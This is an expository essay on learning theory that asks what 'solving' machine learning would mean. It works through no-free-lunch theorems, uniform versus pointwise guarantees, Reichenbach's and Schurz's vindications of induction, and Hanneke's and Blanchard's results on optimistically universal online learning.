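# What it would mean for a mathematical theory to solve machine learning

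## The question and the parts of a learning problem

Machine learning is the branch of computer science that studies programs that use data to improve their predictions. Its mathematical side, learning theory, defines exactly what such a program has to do and proves what is and is not achievable. Researchers have long disagreed about whether the mathematics could ever solve machine learning, and part of the disagreement is about what "solved" means.

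In the blog post *The Limits of Learning Theory*, the machine learning researcher John Langford asked whether an infinitely powerful mathematician, sitting in a room proving theorems about learning, could solve machine learning. He answered no, because a learner needs assumptions that fit the real world and theorems cannot supply them. Langford thought a purely empirical approach could succeed, if "solving" means learning as well as humans do. The post is undated, but its number in the blog's sequence falls between those of his *Some Links* (February 2005) and *Machine Learning Thoughts* (December 2005), which places it in the mid-2000s.

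One commenter disagreed, but first asked what Langford meant by "solve", and guessed that it meant finding an equation for "a super powerful learning system that can solve all solvable problems with speed". With this equation, the commenter added, the mathematician could predict things about the world and solve all sorts of difficult problems. The thread ends without an answer. The guess is useful because it sounds definite, yet nobody could judge it true or false until several of its words were defined.

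### A small example

Suppose a source emits bits one at a time, and so far it has emitted 0 1 0 1 0 1. The task is to predict the next bit.

A learner is a rule that takes data and returns predictions. Here it takes the bits so far and returns a 0 or a 1. The loss is a number that measures how bad a prediction is, such as 0 for a correct bit and 1 for a wrong one. A learner that returns a probability instead of a bit needs a different loss, commonly log loss. This is minus the logarithm of the probability the learner gave to the actual next bit, and it grows without limit as the learner becomes more confident in the wrong bit. A learning problem is a source of data together with a loss, so the same bits with two different losses make two different problems.

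The six bits already seen are the training data. Test error is the average loss on data the learner did not train on. People usually care about test error because a learner can reproduce its training data perfectly just by storing it.

The bits 010101 fit the rule "alternate forever", which predicts that the next bit is 0. They fit the rule "alternate for six bits, then emit only ones" equally well, and it predicts 1. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one prediction to another when the data allow both. A person who answers 0 has a bias towards simple patterns, which most people share so fully that they do not notice it.

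A learner is computable if some program carries it out and always finishes, a condition needed because programs can run forever. *Limits of Computational Learning* (Kötzing, 2012), a set of course notes on guessing how sequences continue, counts the steps each program takes on each input and leaves the count undefined where the program never stops. Not every learner is computable. For example, given a numbering of all programs, a learner could predict 1 for the n-th bit if program n eventually stops and 0 if it does not. This rule fixes exactly one prediction at every step, but no program can carry it out, because no program can decide in general whether other programs stop. Below, a learner need not be computable unless the text says so.

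Much of the theory deals with labelled items rather than sequences. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) starts from an unknown probability distribution over pairs of an item and its label, 0 or 1. The learner receives n pairs drawn independently from this distribution and builds a classifier, a rule that labels any item. The error is the probability that the classifier mislabels the item in a new pair, and the learning curve plots this error against n. To say anything in advance about the curve, the theorist has to assume something about the distribution. The usual assumption is that a chosen class of rules contains a rule with no error, or rules with error arbitrarily close to zero.

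The same division applies to the neural networks behind current AI systems. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists four components of a deep learning system: the architecture (the form of the network), the data, the task (an objective that measures performance) and the learning rule that adjusts the network's parameters. The data and the task make up the learning problem. The architecture and the learning rule, with their settings, make up the learner, and both contribute to its inductive bias.

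### Five choices inside the word "solve"

Defining "solve" requires deciding which problems count, whether a single source of bits, a class of sources or every possible source. A theorem's "for all" clause states this choice. *A question of quantification*, another post on Langford's blog, compares theorems that hold for all sequences of examples, for all training sets and for all distributions over examples. For a learner that predicts one item at a time, a guarantee for all sequences implies one for all distributions, but the reverse does not hold. The post also warns that people often confuse "all distributions" with "all distributions from which the examples are drawn independently". A theorem about independent draws does not cover the alternating source, even if it holds for every distribution the examples could be drawn from, because each of that source's bits depends on the one before.

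A second decision is what counts as success. A learner might have to stop making mistakes after some point, make few mistakes in total, bring its test error below 5 percent with high probability, or only have an error that tends to zero as data accumulate. Even in very simple cases, a learner can meet one of these standards and fail another, as the next example will show.

A learning problem also involves resources: data, computing time, memory and human effort. One of the blog's first posts, which appeared beside *Holy grails of machine learning?*, ranks methods on a scale from tools that help a person make predictions to tools that predict with no human intervention. It reports that methods at the automatic end were finicky and often did not work well. Langford's mathematician has unlimited reasoning but no data from the world outside the room.

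The definition also needs a standard of comparison. Suppose a source flips a biased coin that gives 1 with probability 0.7. A learner that always predicts 1 is wrong 30 percent of the time, and no learner that sees only past flips can do better on average. This learner does badly compared with perfect prediction, but it matches the best possible learner. A learner can also be compared with the best rule in a stated class, the best of a panel of experts, every rival algorithm, or a human.

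The last decision is what the theory must deliver. It could be a formula that defines a learner, a program that someone can run, a proof that a learner meets some standard, or a prediction of how an existing learner will behave. One may exist without the others. A proof that a good learner exists need not contain a program for it, and engineers can run a program for years before anyone can predict its test error. Simon and colleagues describe a shift in their own field from a mathematical study of what is possible to a scientific effort to describe and predict how networks behave. They want quantitative claims that experiments can check, and they value accurate predictions of average behaviour above rigorous bounds on the worst case. A commenter on *The State of Tight Bounds*, another post on Langford's blog, recalls the statistician Leo Breiman's list of reasons for theory, which includes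 comfort (a proof that a method known to work does work), insight into why it works, and innovation.

### Uniform and pointwise guarantees

One distinction appears in nearly all the theorems on the subject. Consider an infinite family of bit sources, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, where source k emits k zeros and then ones forever. A learner predicts 0 until it has seen a 1, and 1 from then on. On source k it makes exactly one mistake, at bit k + 1. If success means that the mistakes eventually stop, the learner succeeds on every source.

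The learner needs k + 1 bits on source k, and k has no upper limit. A cleverer learner would not do better. After n zeros, the source might be number n, whose next bit is 1, or number n + 1, whose next bit is 0. The data are the same in both cases, so the learner makes the same prediction in both and is wrong in one. This holds for every n, so no number of bits fixed in advance is enough for the whole family.

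The learner has a pointwise guarantee, meaning that for each problem there is an amount of data after which it succeeds, and the amount depends on the problem. It does not have a uniform guarantee, which would require one amount of data that is enough for every problem in the family. The two guarantees differ only in the order of "for each problem" and "there is an amount".

If success instead means making few mistakes in total, the same learner does have a uniform guarantee, because it never makes more than one. This guarantee depends on the bits arriving in order. Suppose an opponent can ask about any position, gives the answer after each prediction, and need not settle on a source in advance. With N sources still possible, the opponent can keep asking about the middle of the remaining range and declare each prediction wrong, which forces about log₂ N mistakes. N is unlimited at the start,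 so no common bound exists. The number of mistakes is still finite in each case, because once the learner sees a 1, only finitely many sources remain possible. Bousquet and colleagues use this family, in the form of threshold rules on the whole numbers, to show that a learner can be sure of making finitely many mistakes on each problem even when no single bound covers all problems.

They give another case in which the data are random. Items come in separate groups, with k items in group k, for every whole number k. The true rule gives the label 1 to some of the items in one group and 0 to everything else. The learner memorises the labels it has seen and predicts 0 for all other items. If all the examples come from group k, its items are equally likely, and half of them carry the label 1, then the expected error after n examples is ½ × (1 − 1/k)ⁿ, which falls exponentially as n grows. With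 10 items and 100 examples, the error is about 0.001 percent. With 1,000 items and 100 examples, it is about 45 percent, and the learner needs about 10,000 examples to reach 0.002 percent.

No learner can avoid the dependence on k. For any sample size n, choose the group with 2n items and set the labels by coin flips. The n examples reveal the labels of at most half the items, and the learner can only guess the rest, so its error averages at least one quarter. Some labelling must then give an error at least that high. Although every problem in the class is learnable at an exponential rate, at every sample size there is one on which the learner's error is still at least one quarter.

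Learning theorists have traditionally sought uniform guarantees, which are the basis of the field's classical framework, the PAC ("probably approximately correct") model. Bousquet and colleagues consider this too pessimistic as an account of practice, because it lets the worst-case problem change with the sample size, whereas someone training a model usually has one fixed source and can collect more data from it. They instead study pointwise guarantees, under the name "universal learning". Their objection is fair, but pointwise guarantees have a drawback. With the bit sources, the learner's one mistake is still to come after a million zeros, and nothing in the data shows whether it will fall on the next bit or a billion bits later.

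Pointwise guarantees also vary in strength. In the stronger kind, the error after n examples is at most C × R(cn), where R is a known rate, such as exponential decay, and only the constants C and c depend on the problem. In the weakest kind, the error tends to zero on every problem, but for any rate, however slow, some problem has a learning curve that repeatedly lies above it. *Agnostic Marginal-Nonuniform Learning* (2026) describes two notions between uniform and fully pointwise guarantees. In one, the rate may depend on how often each item appears but not on the rule that labels the items, and in the other it may depend on the rule but not on the frequencies.

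### The candidate definition, phrase by phrase

The commenter's proposal addresses what the theory should deliver, which problems count and which resources matter. It includes no measure of success or standard of comparison beyond the words "super powerful".

Requiring an "equation" is a weaker condition than it seems, because deep learning already has one. In its basic form, the learning rule changes each parameter of a network by a small step in the direction that most reduces the loss, and one line of algebra states this exactly. Simon and colleagues point out that nothing about the process is hidden, and that a theory is hard to develop because the rule has complex effects when applied to a large network and real data. An equation can thus describe a powerful learning system completely without letting its users predict how well it will do. An equation can also define a learner that nobody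 can run, like the rule above about programs that stop. The commenter expected the mathematician to use the equation to make predictions, so the definition has to state whether the learner must be computable, or whether an infinitely powerful mathematician may evaluate formulas that no program can.

The meaning of "all solvable problems" depends on which learners are supposed to be able to solve them. If a problem is solvable whenever some learner succeeds on it, then "solvable" excludes no fixed sequence of bits, because for each sequence there is a possible learner that outputs it. A reply under Langford's post makes a similar point, that the best bias on any particular learning problem is the solution itself. The phrase excludes more if "solvable" means solvable by a computable learner, or by a learner that must handle a whole class of problems without being told which one it faces. For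 random sources, the definition also has to specify what counts as success, since the biased coin is unsolvable if success means perfect prediction but easy if it means doing as well as anyone could.

"With speed" could refer to data or to computation, and a learner can be fast in one and slow in the other. A few hundred bits may be enough to identify the rule behind a sequence, even if a computer would need longer than the age of the universe to work out the next bit from that rule. Speed in data can be either uniform or pointwise. The memorising learner is fast in the pointwise sense because its error falls exponentially on every problem in its class, yet after 100 examples it is still wrong almost half the time on a group of 1,000 items. No learner is fast in the uniform sense, even for the sources that emit k zeros and then ones, if success means that the mistakes have stopped.

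## Solving every possible problem

In the most demanding sense, solving machine learning would require one learner that does well on every learning problem. The no-free-lunch theorems, results from the 1990s onwards, rule this out. Their proofs are short, and a case with four items is enough to show the main idea.

### Four items and sixteen labellings

Suppose the only possible items are A, B, C and D, and each is labelled 0 or 1. There are 2⁴ = 16 labellings. A learner sees that A and B are both labelled 0, and must predict the labels of C and D. Four labellings fit what it has seen. The table shows the number of mistakes made by a learner that predicts 0 for both, matching what it has seen, and by a contrary learner that predicts 1 for both.

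| True labels of C and D | Mistakes when predicting 0, 0 | Mistakes when predicting 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 0 |

Both learners make four mistakes in eight predictions. Any other learner does the same, because whatever it predicts for C is wrong under two of the four labellings, and the same is true for D. If A and B had other labels, a different four labellings would fit, but the count would not change. Averaged over all sixteen labellings, every learner is wrong on exactly half of the unseen items.

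### Wolpert's theorem

*The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) proved a general version for off-training-set error, which counts only items the learner has not already seen. *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) states the result for a finite set of items, which may appear with any frequencies, and a learner that gets fewer examples than there are items. If the probability that an item's label is 1 is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 for each item, then every learner has an expected off-training-set error of exactly one half.

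Wolpert concluded that for any two learners, the first beats the second on as many problems as the second beats the first, if the problems are weighted appropriately. His best-known example is cross-validation, a standard way to choose between learners. In its simplest form, the user holds back part of the data, trains each learner on the rest, and keeps the one that makes the fewest mistakes on the part held back. "Anti-cross-validation" keeps the one that makes the most mistakes. Under Wolpert's weighting, the two methods are equally good.

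The result depends on the loss. Wolpert (1995) notes that some learners do better than others under quadratic loss, the square of the gap between prediction and label. If the labels 0 and 1 are equally likely, a learner that always answers ½ has a loss of ¼, while one that answers 0 or 1 has an average loss of ½. Leaving out seen items can make little difference. For items with 40 yes-or-no features, all combinations equally likely, and fewer than a million examples, Sterkenburg and Grünwald put the expected gap between off-training-set error and ordinary error at about one in a million or less.

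### A version that needs no average over problems

*Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) proves a theorem of a different form. For any learner, and any number of examples smaller than half the number of possible items, there is a distribution over labelled items such that some rule predicts every label perfectly, yet the learner's error is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. The error is the ordinary kind, which includes items the learner has already seen. *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* (Hirata, 2026) gives a proof that the proof assistant Isabelle can check.

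The proof builds on the coin-flip argument in the previous section. Averaged over all labellings of 2m equally likely items, the learner's error after m examples is at least ¼, so at least one labelling gives an error of ¼ or more. The textbook makes the guessing step precise by pairing labellings that differ only on one unseen item. The learner gets the same data from both labellings in a pair, so it makes the same prediction and is wrong for exactly one of them.

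The last step turns an expected error into a probability. Let p be the probability that the error exceeds 1/8. The error is never more than 1, so its expected value is at most p + (1 − p)/8, which can reach ¼ only if p is at least 1/7.

These figures look mild because the proof uses only twice as many items as examples. An exercise in the textbook shows that with k times as many items as examples, the lower bound on the expected error rises from ¼ to ½ − 1/(2k). Forty yes-or-no features give about 1.1 trillion possible items. For any learner given a million examples, there is then some problem on which its expected error is above 49.999 percent, about as bad as guessing. A different learner that always returns the correct rule for that problem makes no mistakes on it, so the problem is not hard in itself.

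### From the theorems to a sceptical conclusion

Some readers have taken these results to show that no theory could ever justify a learner. Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. A learner is a rule that takes data and returns predictions.
2. For every learner there is a possible problem on which it does badly while another learner does well.
3. Pure reasoning cannot exclude any possible problem, so a proof that a learner will do well must assume something about which problems occur.
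4. Only experience could support such an assumption, and to extend past experience to new problems is already to trust some learner.
5. Therefore no theory can justify a learner.

The theorems support only the part of the argument that says learning needs an assumption. Wolpert concluded in *On the Connection between In-sample Testing and Generalization Error* that anyone who fits a rule to training data and expects it to work on new data is assuming something about the physical universe. Langford reached roughly the same conclusion and went no further. The charge of circularity comes from David Hume's eighteenth-century argument about induction, which Sterkenburg and Grünwald compare with the theorems in detail. Hume held that neither logic nor experience can show that the future will resemble the past, and the theorems concern only the claim about logic.

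A more radical argument relies on Wolpert's claim that all learners are equal on average, rather than on the existence of a problem on which a learner does badly. This argument would make the choice between cross-validation and its opposite arbitrary, but it depends entirely on how one takes the average.

### What the uniform average assumes

Treating all sixteen labellings of A, B, C and D as equally likely means assuming that four independent coin flips set the labels. Under the same assumption, someone who has seen a million items, all labelled 0, must still give even odds that the next one is labelled 0. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite a 1995 paper by Rao and colleagues, who described this as a universe in which learning is impossible. They also cite the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, who pointed out that the matching assumption for infinite bit sequences gives probability 1 to the set of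 sequences that no program can produce. Someone who adopts the uniform average is therefore certain in advance that there is no pattern to find, even though the average looks neutral.

Wolpert replied that other weightings of problems could favour either of two learners, and that averaging over all possible weightings makes the learners equal again. He argued that users must show that the true weighting suits their learner before they claim a formal justification for it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that this takes a uniform average over weightings instead of problems, which needs just as much defence. They also doubt that it makes sense to speak of an objective probability distribution from which the universe draws learning problems. Wolpert himself thought that some learners do better than others in practice, but that nobody can prove this without assumptions.

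This is a good objection to the claim that all learners are equivalent, but it does not affect the textbook theorem. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David average over labellings only to show that for each learner there is one on which it fails, and that labelling exists however rarely it occurs in practice. So there is still no universal learner, and the question is whether this makes every learner unjustifiable.

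### Justification relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald think it does not, because many standard methods do not fit the sceptical argument's definition of a learner. These methods take two inputs, the data and a model, which is a class of rules that the user considers promising. A method becomes a learner in the theorem's sense only after the user supplies the model, and the choice of model provides the inductive bias.

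The main example is empirical risk minimisation, which returns the rule in the class that makes the fewest mistakes on the data. Suppose the examples are independent draws from one distribution and the class contains N rules. After n examples, the expected error exceeds that of the best rule in the class by at most √(ln N / (2n)), whatever the distribution. With 1,000 rules and 10,000 examples, this is about 1.9 percentage points. Choosing the rule with the most mistakes instead gives an expected error within the same distance of the worst rule's. A similar bound holds for a simple form of cross-validation. With 100 candidate learners and 10,000 examples, its expected error is at most about 2.1 percentage points above that of the best candidate trained on half the data.

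These guarantees hold for every distribution, so they also hold under Wolpert's uniform average, where both methods have an error of one half. The two results are consistent because, under that average, the best and worst rules in the class are both expected to have errors close to one half, so getting close to the best rule doesn't help. If the class does contain a good rule, the guarantees are useful, and the opposite method has no comparable guarantee.

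A critic could object that empirical risk minimisation has its own bias, since it relies on rules that did well on past data also doing well on new data. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept this, but trace the bias to the assumption that data are drawn independently from a single distribution. Under that assumption, the bias is provably correct.

The choice of model still needs support. Sterkenburg and Grünwald draw here on the philosopher Elliott Sober, who argued that Hume confused two claims. Every inductive inference needs some assumption, but it does not follow that they all need the same one, such as the uniformity of nature. An engineer who predicts machine failures can therefore defend a model with knowledge about machines, without a theory of the whole universe. That knowledge came from earlier inferences with their own assumptions, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald concede that the chain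 has no obvious end. They conclude that the theorems leave the old problem of induction unchanged.

This convincingly answers the claim that learning theory cannot give a reason to prefer one method to another, but it is less help to someone choosing a learner today. Sterkenburg (2024), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, notes that the guarantees describe how reliable a method is before the data arrive, and do not strictly apply to the rule it then selects. The defence is also harder to apply to neural networks. A large network can represent almost any function, so the class of rules imposes hardly any bias, and much of the preference for some rules over others comes from the training procedure. Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge that method and model do not separate cleanly in neural networks, so their defence is weakest for the systems people now use most.

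### Belot's results for sequences

The theorems discussed so far concern labelled items. *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (Belot, 2020) studies learners that predict the next bit of an infinite sequence, and proves results that don't require weighting the problems. These results are also stronger than the textbook theorem in one respect, because they compare how many problems a learner fails on with how many it solves.

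Suppose first that a learner succeeds on an infinite sequence of bits if it eventually stops making mistakes. After any finite string of bits, exactly one infinite continuation matches all of the learner's later predictions. Every sequence on which the learner succeeds must therefore be one of these continuations. One can number all the finite strings 1, 2, 3 and so on, so one can also number the sequences on which the learner succeeds. No numbered list contains every infinite sequence, and the failures outnumber the successes in the same sense that the real numbers outnumber the whole numbers.

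Every learner also has what Belot calls an evil twin, which makes the opposite prediction each time, so the two never succeed on the same sequence. No learner is best, but some are strictly better than others. Given any learner and a numbered list of sequences it fails on, one can build a second learner that succeeds on every sequence the first does, and on every sequence on the list. The second learner alternates between copying the first and following the earliest sequence on the list that fits the data, switching whenever it makes a mistake.

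A weaker standard allows mistakes forever, provided their share of all predictions tends to zero. A learner can then succeed on more sequences than even an infinite numbered list could hold. For example, a learner that always predicts 1 succeeds on every sequence whose bits are all 1 except possibly at positions 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Belot shows that the sequences on which a learner succeeds are still rare in a topological sense, because they form a meagre set. A set is meagre if, when two players take turns adding blocks of bits to a growing sequence, the second player can always keep the sequence out of the set. Here the second player can do so by adding, on every turn, enough bits that contradict the learner's predictions to bring the share of mistakes up to one half. Belot proves matching results for learners that return probabilities.

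A meagre set can still be highly probable, however. For every probability distribution over sequences, some meagre set has probability 1, which Belot uses in one of his own proofs. A learner whose successes form a meagre set could therefore still succeed on all the data it ever receives.

### Which definitions escape

The textbook theorem shows that no learner with a fixed amount of data can do well on every labelling of a much larger set of items. The theorem also covers learners that no program can implement, so unlimited reasoning would not help Langford's mathematician design an exception.

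Restricting the labellings can avoid this result, because the proof needs every labelling of the 2m items to be possible. For example, the items might be numbers, and the true rule might label them 1 below some cut-off and 0 above it. There are infinitely many such rules, but a bound in *Understanding Machine Learning* shows that 369 examples are enough for an error of at most 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. A definition could also cover only the problems that occur in the real world. Whether some biases suit those problems would then be an empirical question.

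Another change is to ask only for a pointwise guarantee. With finitely many items, the memorising learner of the previous section has such a guarantee for every fixed labelling. Preetum Nakkiran's learner, which no rival algorithm can beat in the long run, appears to be a counterexample but isn't, because its guarantee is also only pointwise.

It also helps to require success only on sequences that a program can produce. Programs can be numbered, so these sequences can be too, and Belot's construction gives a learner that eventually stops making mistakes on each of them. That learner cannot be computable, because a program can run any computable learner and output the opposite of each prediction, which produces a computable sequence on which the learner is always wrong.

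Requiring a learner to succeed only on "solvable" problems does not help if a problem counts as solvable whenever at least one learner succeeds on it. Every labelling in the textbook proof is solvable in that sense, so the proof still applies.

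## Solving every problem that can be solved

Almost every problem counts as "solvable" if rival learners may already contain the answers. A more useful definition has to limit the rival learners or what they may know in advance. Philosophers worked on the goal of solving every solvable problem before learning theorists did, because it offers a reply to Hume that does not require proving that induction works.

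### Reichenbach's vindication of induction

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach accepted that nobody can show induction to be reliable. In *Experience and Prediction* (1938), he compared relying on induction to having an operation when gravely ill. The doctor does not know whether the operation will help but knows that nothing else could, so the patient has good reason to accept it. Briesen, in *In Defence of Science*, describes this as a claim that induction is optimal, meaning never worse than any alternative and possibly better. *Reichenbach's Transcendental Probability* (2013) calls it a vindication, because induction offers the prospect of scientific progress whenever progress is possible.

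Reichenbach's "straight rule" estimates the long-run frequency of an event by its frequency so far. If 70 of the first 100 bits are 1, the estimate is 0.7. The estimates approach the long-run frequency whenever it exists, because that is what a limit means, and no other rule can find a limit that doesn't exist. For example, a source might emit one 1, two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s and so on, doubling the block length each time. The fraction of 1s so far is then exactly a third after every block of 0s and more than two thirds after every block of 1s, so it never settles.

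The argument is sound, but its conclusion is weak. The guarantee is only pointwise, so the estimate may still be far from the limit after any number of bits. The argument also doesn't single out one rule, since adding 1/n to the observed frequency after n bits leads to the same limit. And finding a frequency is different from predicting the next bit. The doubling blocks have no limiting frequency, yet anyone who spots the pattern can predict every bit. On the source 010101..., the straight rule correctly finds a frequency of one half, but that doesn't help predict the next bit.

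If success means predicting the bits, no method succeeds on every source that some other method can predict, because each method fails on some source that another predicts perfectly. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, finds Reichenbach's own version unconvincing but sees more promise in the general idea if the competing methods are limited, for instance to those a program can carry out.

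### Competing with accessible methods

Gerhard Schurz limits the rivals to accessible methods, whose track records and current predictions the forecaster can see. The forecaster then uses meta-induction, Schurz's term for applying induction to the methods' past success instead of to the events.

The obvious strategy of copying whichever method has done best so far can fail badly. Suppose there are two methods, and each is wrong exactly when the forecaster copies it. Then the forecaster is wrong every time, while the better method is right at least half the time. Similarly, a stock tip can stop being good because too many investors follow it.

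Schurz's preferred strategy predicts a weighted average of all the methods' predictions, and a method's weight grows exponentially with the amount by which its total success exceeds the forecaster's. With m methods and losses between 0 and 1, the forecaster's average loss after n rounds exceeds that of the best method by at most 1.78 × √(ln m / n). For ten methods, this is about 0.085 after 1,000 rounds and 0.0085 after 100,000. Unlike Reichenbach's pointwise guarantee, this one is uniform, because the same bound holds for every sequence of events, even one that an opponent chooses. It requires a fixed, finite set of methods and predictions that the forecaster can average. The loss must also be convex, meaning that the loss of an average of two predictions is never greater than the average of their losses.

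Schurz uses this theorem in a two-step defence of ordinary induction. First, mathematics shows that it is reasonable to follow the methods with the best records. Second, inductive methods have had the best records so far. Pitts (2023), in *Does Meta-induction Justify Induction*, thinks that Schurz has largely solved the problem of short-run performance but that localised disagreement between methods remains a difficulty. Such disagreement could cause trouble because two methods that have agreed on every past case have the same record, so meta-induction cannot choose between them when they first disagree.

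The theorem also doesn't guarantee that any of the available methods is good. If all ten are useless, following the best of them is useless too. As a solution to machine learning, the theorem therefore covers only the problems that one of these methods already solves, rather than every solvable problem.

### The optimist's assumption

The learning theorist Steve Hanneke proposed a definition that depends on the data instead of a list of rivals. In Hanneke (2017), *Learning Whenever Learning is Possible*, a data process produces a sequence of items, which may be random and need not be independent. An unknown target rule assigns a label to each item. In the online version of the problem, the learner sees an item, predicts its label, and then sees the true label. The learner is universally consistent under the process if, for every possible target rule, its average loss tends to zero with probability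 1. (Technically the rules must be measurable, a mild condition that excludes only very strange ones.)

A process is learnable if some learner is universally consistent under it. That learner may be designed for the particular process, but it must work for every target rule, so the answers cannot be built into it. A learner is optimistically universal if it is universally consistent under every learnable process, so its design cannot depend on which process it faces.

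Some processes are not learnable. *Open Problem* (Hanneke, 2021) gives the example of the sequence 1, 2, 3, and so on. Every item is new, so if coin flips set the labels, any learner is wrong half the time on average. The sequence 1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, 4, and so on is learnable, because a learner that memorises labels makes at most one mistake per distinct item. The first 500,500 items include only 1,000 distinct ones, so the error rate is below 0.2 percent, and the share of new items keeps falling.

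Hanneke calls the assumption that learning is possible the optimist's assumption, and it is the weakest one that can support a guarantee of this kind. If someone proves that a learner is universally consistent under every process that meets some condition, such as independent draws, then every such process is learnable, so the condition already implies the optimist's assumption. An optimistically universal learner needs only that assumption, and if it fails to be universally consistent under a process, so does every other learner.

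This reasoning does not show that an optimistically universal learner exists, because different learnable processes may need different learners. The user also can't check the assumption from the data. Hanneke proves that, when there are infinitely many possible items, no statistical test can reliably tell learnable processes from unlearnable ones, even with unlimited data. Like Reichenbach's patient, the user has to go ahead without knowing whether success is possible.

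### When a single learner exists

Hanneke studied two settings besides the online one. An inductive learner trains on n labelled items and then stops changing its classifier. A self-adaptive learner also receives only n labelled items, but it can keep revising its classifier as it sees more unlabelled ones.

The same processes are learnable in both settings. Roughly, the process must not keep moving into new regions. For any sequence of ever smaller sets of items that shrinks to nothing, the long-run share of items that fall in these sets must also shrink to zero. Independent draws from a fixed distribution meet this condition, and so does any stationary process, one whose statistics do not change over time. The sequence 1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 3 and so on fails it because, for any number k, nearly all its items are eventually larger than k. A learner that no longer receives labels therefore faces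 mostly items whose labels it never saw. The online learner can handle this sequence because it continues to receive labels.

The same processes are learnable with inductive and self-adaptive learners. Hanneke constructs a self-adaptive learner that is optimistically universal, and proves that no inductive learner can be when the items come from a continuous range such as the real numbers. Every learnable process has an inductive learner that works, but that learner must be chosen to suit the process. A self-adaptive learner can use the unlabelled test items to make up for not knowing the process in advance. Hanneke points out that few common methods adjust to unlabelled test items, and suggests that researchers study variants that do.

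The online setting remained open, and in 2021 Hanneke offered $5,000 to anyone who could settle whether an optimistically universal online learner exists, and another $1,000 for deciding whether a proposed condition exactly describes the learnable processes. Under this condition, however the possible items are divided into countably many regions, the number of regions the process has visited after T items must grow more slowly than T. Every learnable process must satisfy it, because if a fixed share of items kept landing in new regions and a coin flip set each region's label, the learner would be wrong on half of those items on average.

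Memorising labels was known to be enough if the possible items can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, or if the process is not random. It fails on random draws from the interval between 0 and 1, because with probability 1 no item ever repeats.

### How a cap repairs nearest-neighbour prediction

A natural candidate was the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each new item the label of the closest item seen so far. It is universally consistent for independent draws from the interval, but Blanchard (2022) proved in *Universal Online Learning* that it is not optimistically universal.

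The proof uses a process that alternates between a randomly chosen fraction whose denominator is a power of two, such as 3/8, and a burst of other points that close in on it. Each point in the burst is a quarter as far from the fraction as the one before. The target rule labels such fractions 1 and everything else 0. Each point in the burst is therefore nearer to the fraction than to the previous point, so the nearest-neighbour rule predicts 1 for the entire burst and is wrong every time. The bursts gradually get longer, so the error rate tends to 100 percent. The process is still learnable, because over the long run the points spread evenly across the interval. Taking a majority vote among several neighbours does not help unless the number of neighbours grows almost as fast as the data.

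Blanchard solved this by limiting how often the learner may use each stored item. The rule, 2C1NN ("2-capped 1-nearest neighbour"), returns the known label if the new item has appeared before. Otherwise it copies the label of the nearest stored item, adds the new item to the store, and deletes any stored item that it has now used twice.

The table shows a burst around 3/8 = 0.375, which has the label 1, assuming no other stored items are nearby. The true label of every item in the table is 0.

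| New item | Nearest-neighbour rule predicts | Stored item that 2C1NN uses | 2C1NN predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.415 | 1 (wrong) | 0.375, first use | 1 (wrong) |
| 0.385 | 1 (wrong) | 0.375, second use, then deleted | 1 (wrong) |
| 0.3775 | 1 (wrong) | 0.385 | 0 (right) |
| 0.375625 | 1 (wrong) | 0.3775 | 0 (right) |

After the second mistake, the misleading fraction is gone and the later points are copies of each other. The capped rule makes at most three mistakes per burst, including one on the fraction itself. As the bursts get longer, the share of mistakes tends to zero.

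To prove that this works in general, Blanchard first considers items between 0 and 1, a target rule that changes its label at ½, and a cap of four. Because no stored item can cause more than four mistakes, a steady rate of mistakes would require a long chain of items approaching ½, each closer than the last by at least a certain factor. Dividing the interval into ever narrower regions near ½ would then place a fixed share of the items in new regions, which contradicts Hanneke's condition. Blanchard extends the argument to all target rules, to much more general kinds of items, and to a cap of two. The proof settled both open problems by showing that 2C1NN is optimistically universal and that Hanneke's condition exactly describes the learnable processes.

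For bounded losses and noiseless labels, one simple rule solves every online problem that is solvable in Hanneke's sense. *Universal Regression with Adversarial Responses* (Blanchard and Jaillet, 2022) extended the result to labels that may be noisy or chosen by an opponent who reacts to the learner's past predictions. Success in this setting means doing as well in the long run as any fixed rule. For ordinary classification, the learnable processes stay the same, and an optimistically universal learner still exists, although it is more complicated than 2C1NN.

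### Changing the loss or the feedback

All of this depends on the loss having an upper limit. If the loss on a single mistake can be arbitrarily large, a process is learnable only if, with probability 1, it visits finitely many distinct items. Otherwise, a target rule can make the loss on each new item larger than the last, and a loss greater than t in round t is enough to put the average loss through that round above 1. Even independent draws from an interval are then unlearnable. Memorisation is optimistically universal in this setting only because almost no process is learnable.

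Blanchard and Jaillet show that much of the loss of generality comes from allowing arbitrarily extreme labels. They restore learning for the larger class of processes by requiring that very large values contribute little to the long-run average.

Whether an optimistically universal learner exists also depends on the type of feedback. In a contextual bandit problem, the learner sees some information (the context), chooses an action, and sees the reward for that action only. An online shop, for example, sees a customer and recommends a product, but never finds out whether the customer would have bought a different one. If there are finitely many actions and the relationship between contexts, actions and rewards stays fixed, an optimistically universal learner exists. *Adversarial Rewards in Universal Learning for Contextual Bandits* (Blanchard, Hanneke and Jaillet, 2023) proves that none exists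 if this relationship can change over time, at least when there are finitely many actions and the contexts come from a continuous range. This is true even if the changes do not depend on what the learner does.

They trace the impossibility to a conflict between two strategies. A learner can personalise, finding the best action separately for each context, or generalise, pooling what it learns across contexts. Each strategy succeeds on some processes. In the proof, the contexts in each phase first appear at random and then repeat many times. One action reliably gives a fairly high reward, while the other is a gamble whose reward varies between contexts. To succeed on the random version of the process, the learner has to try the gamble less and less often. The proof then fixes one outcome of all the random choices. On this fixed sequence, the best policy takes the gamble in exactly those contexts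 where it gives the higher reward. A learner that personalised would have found those contexts, but this one never does because it has stopped trying the gamble.

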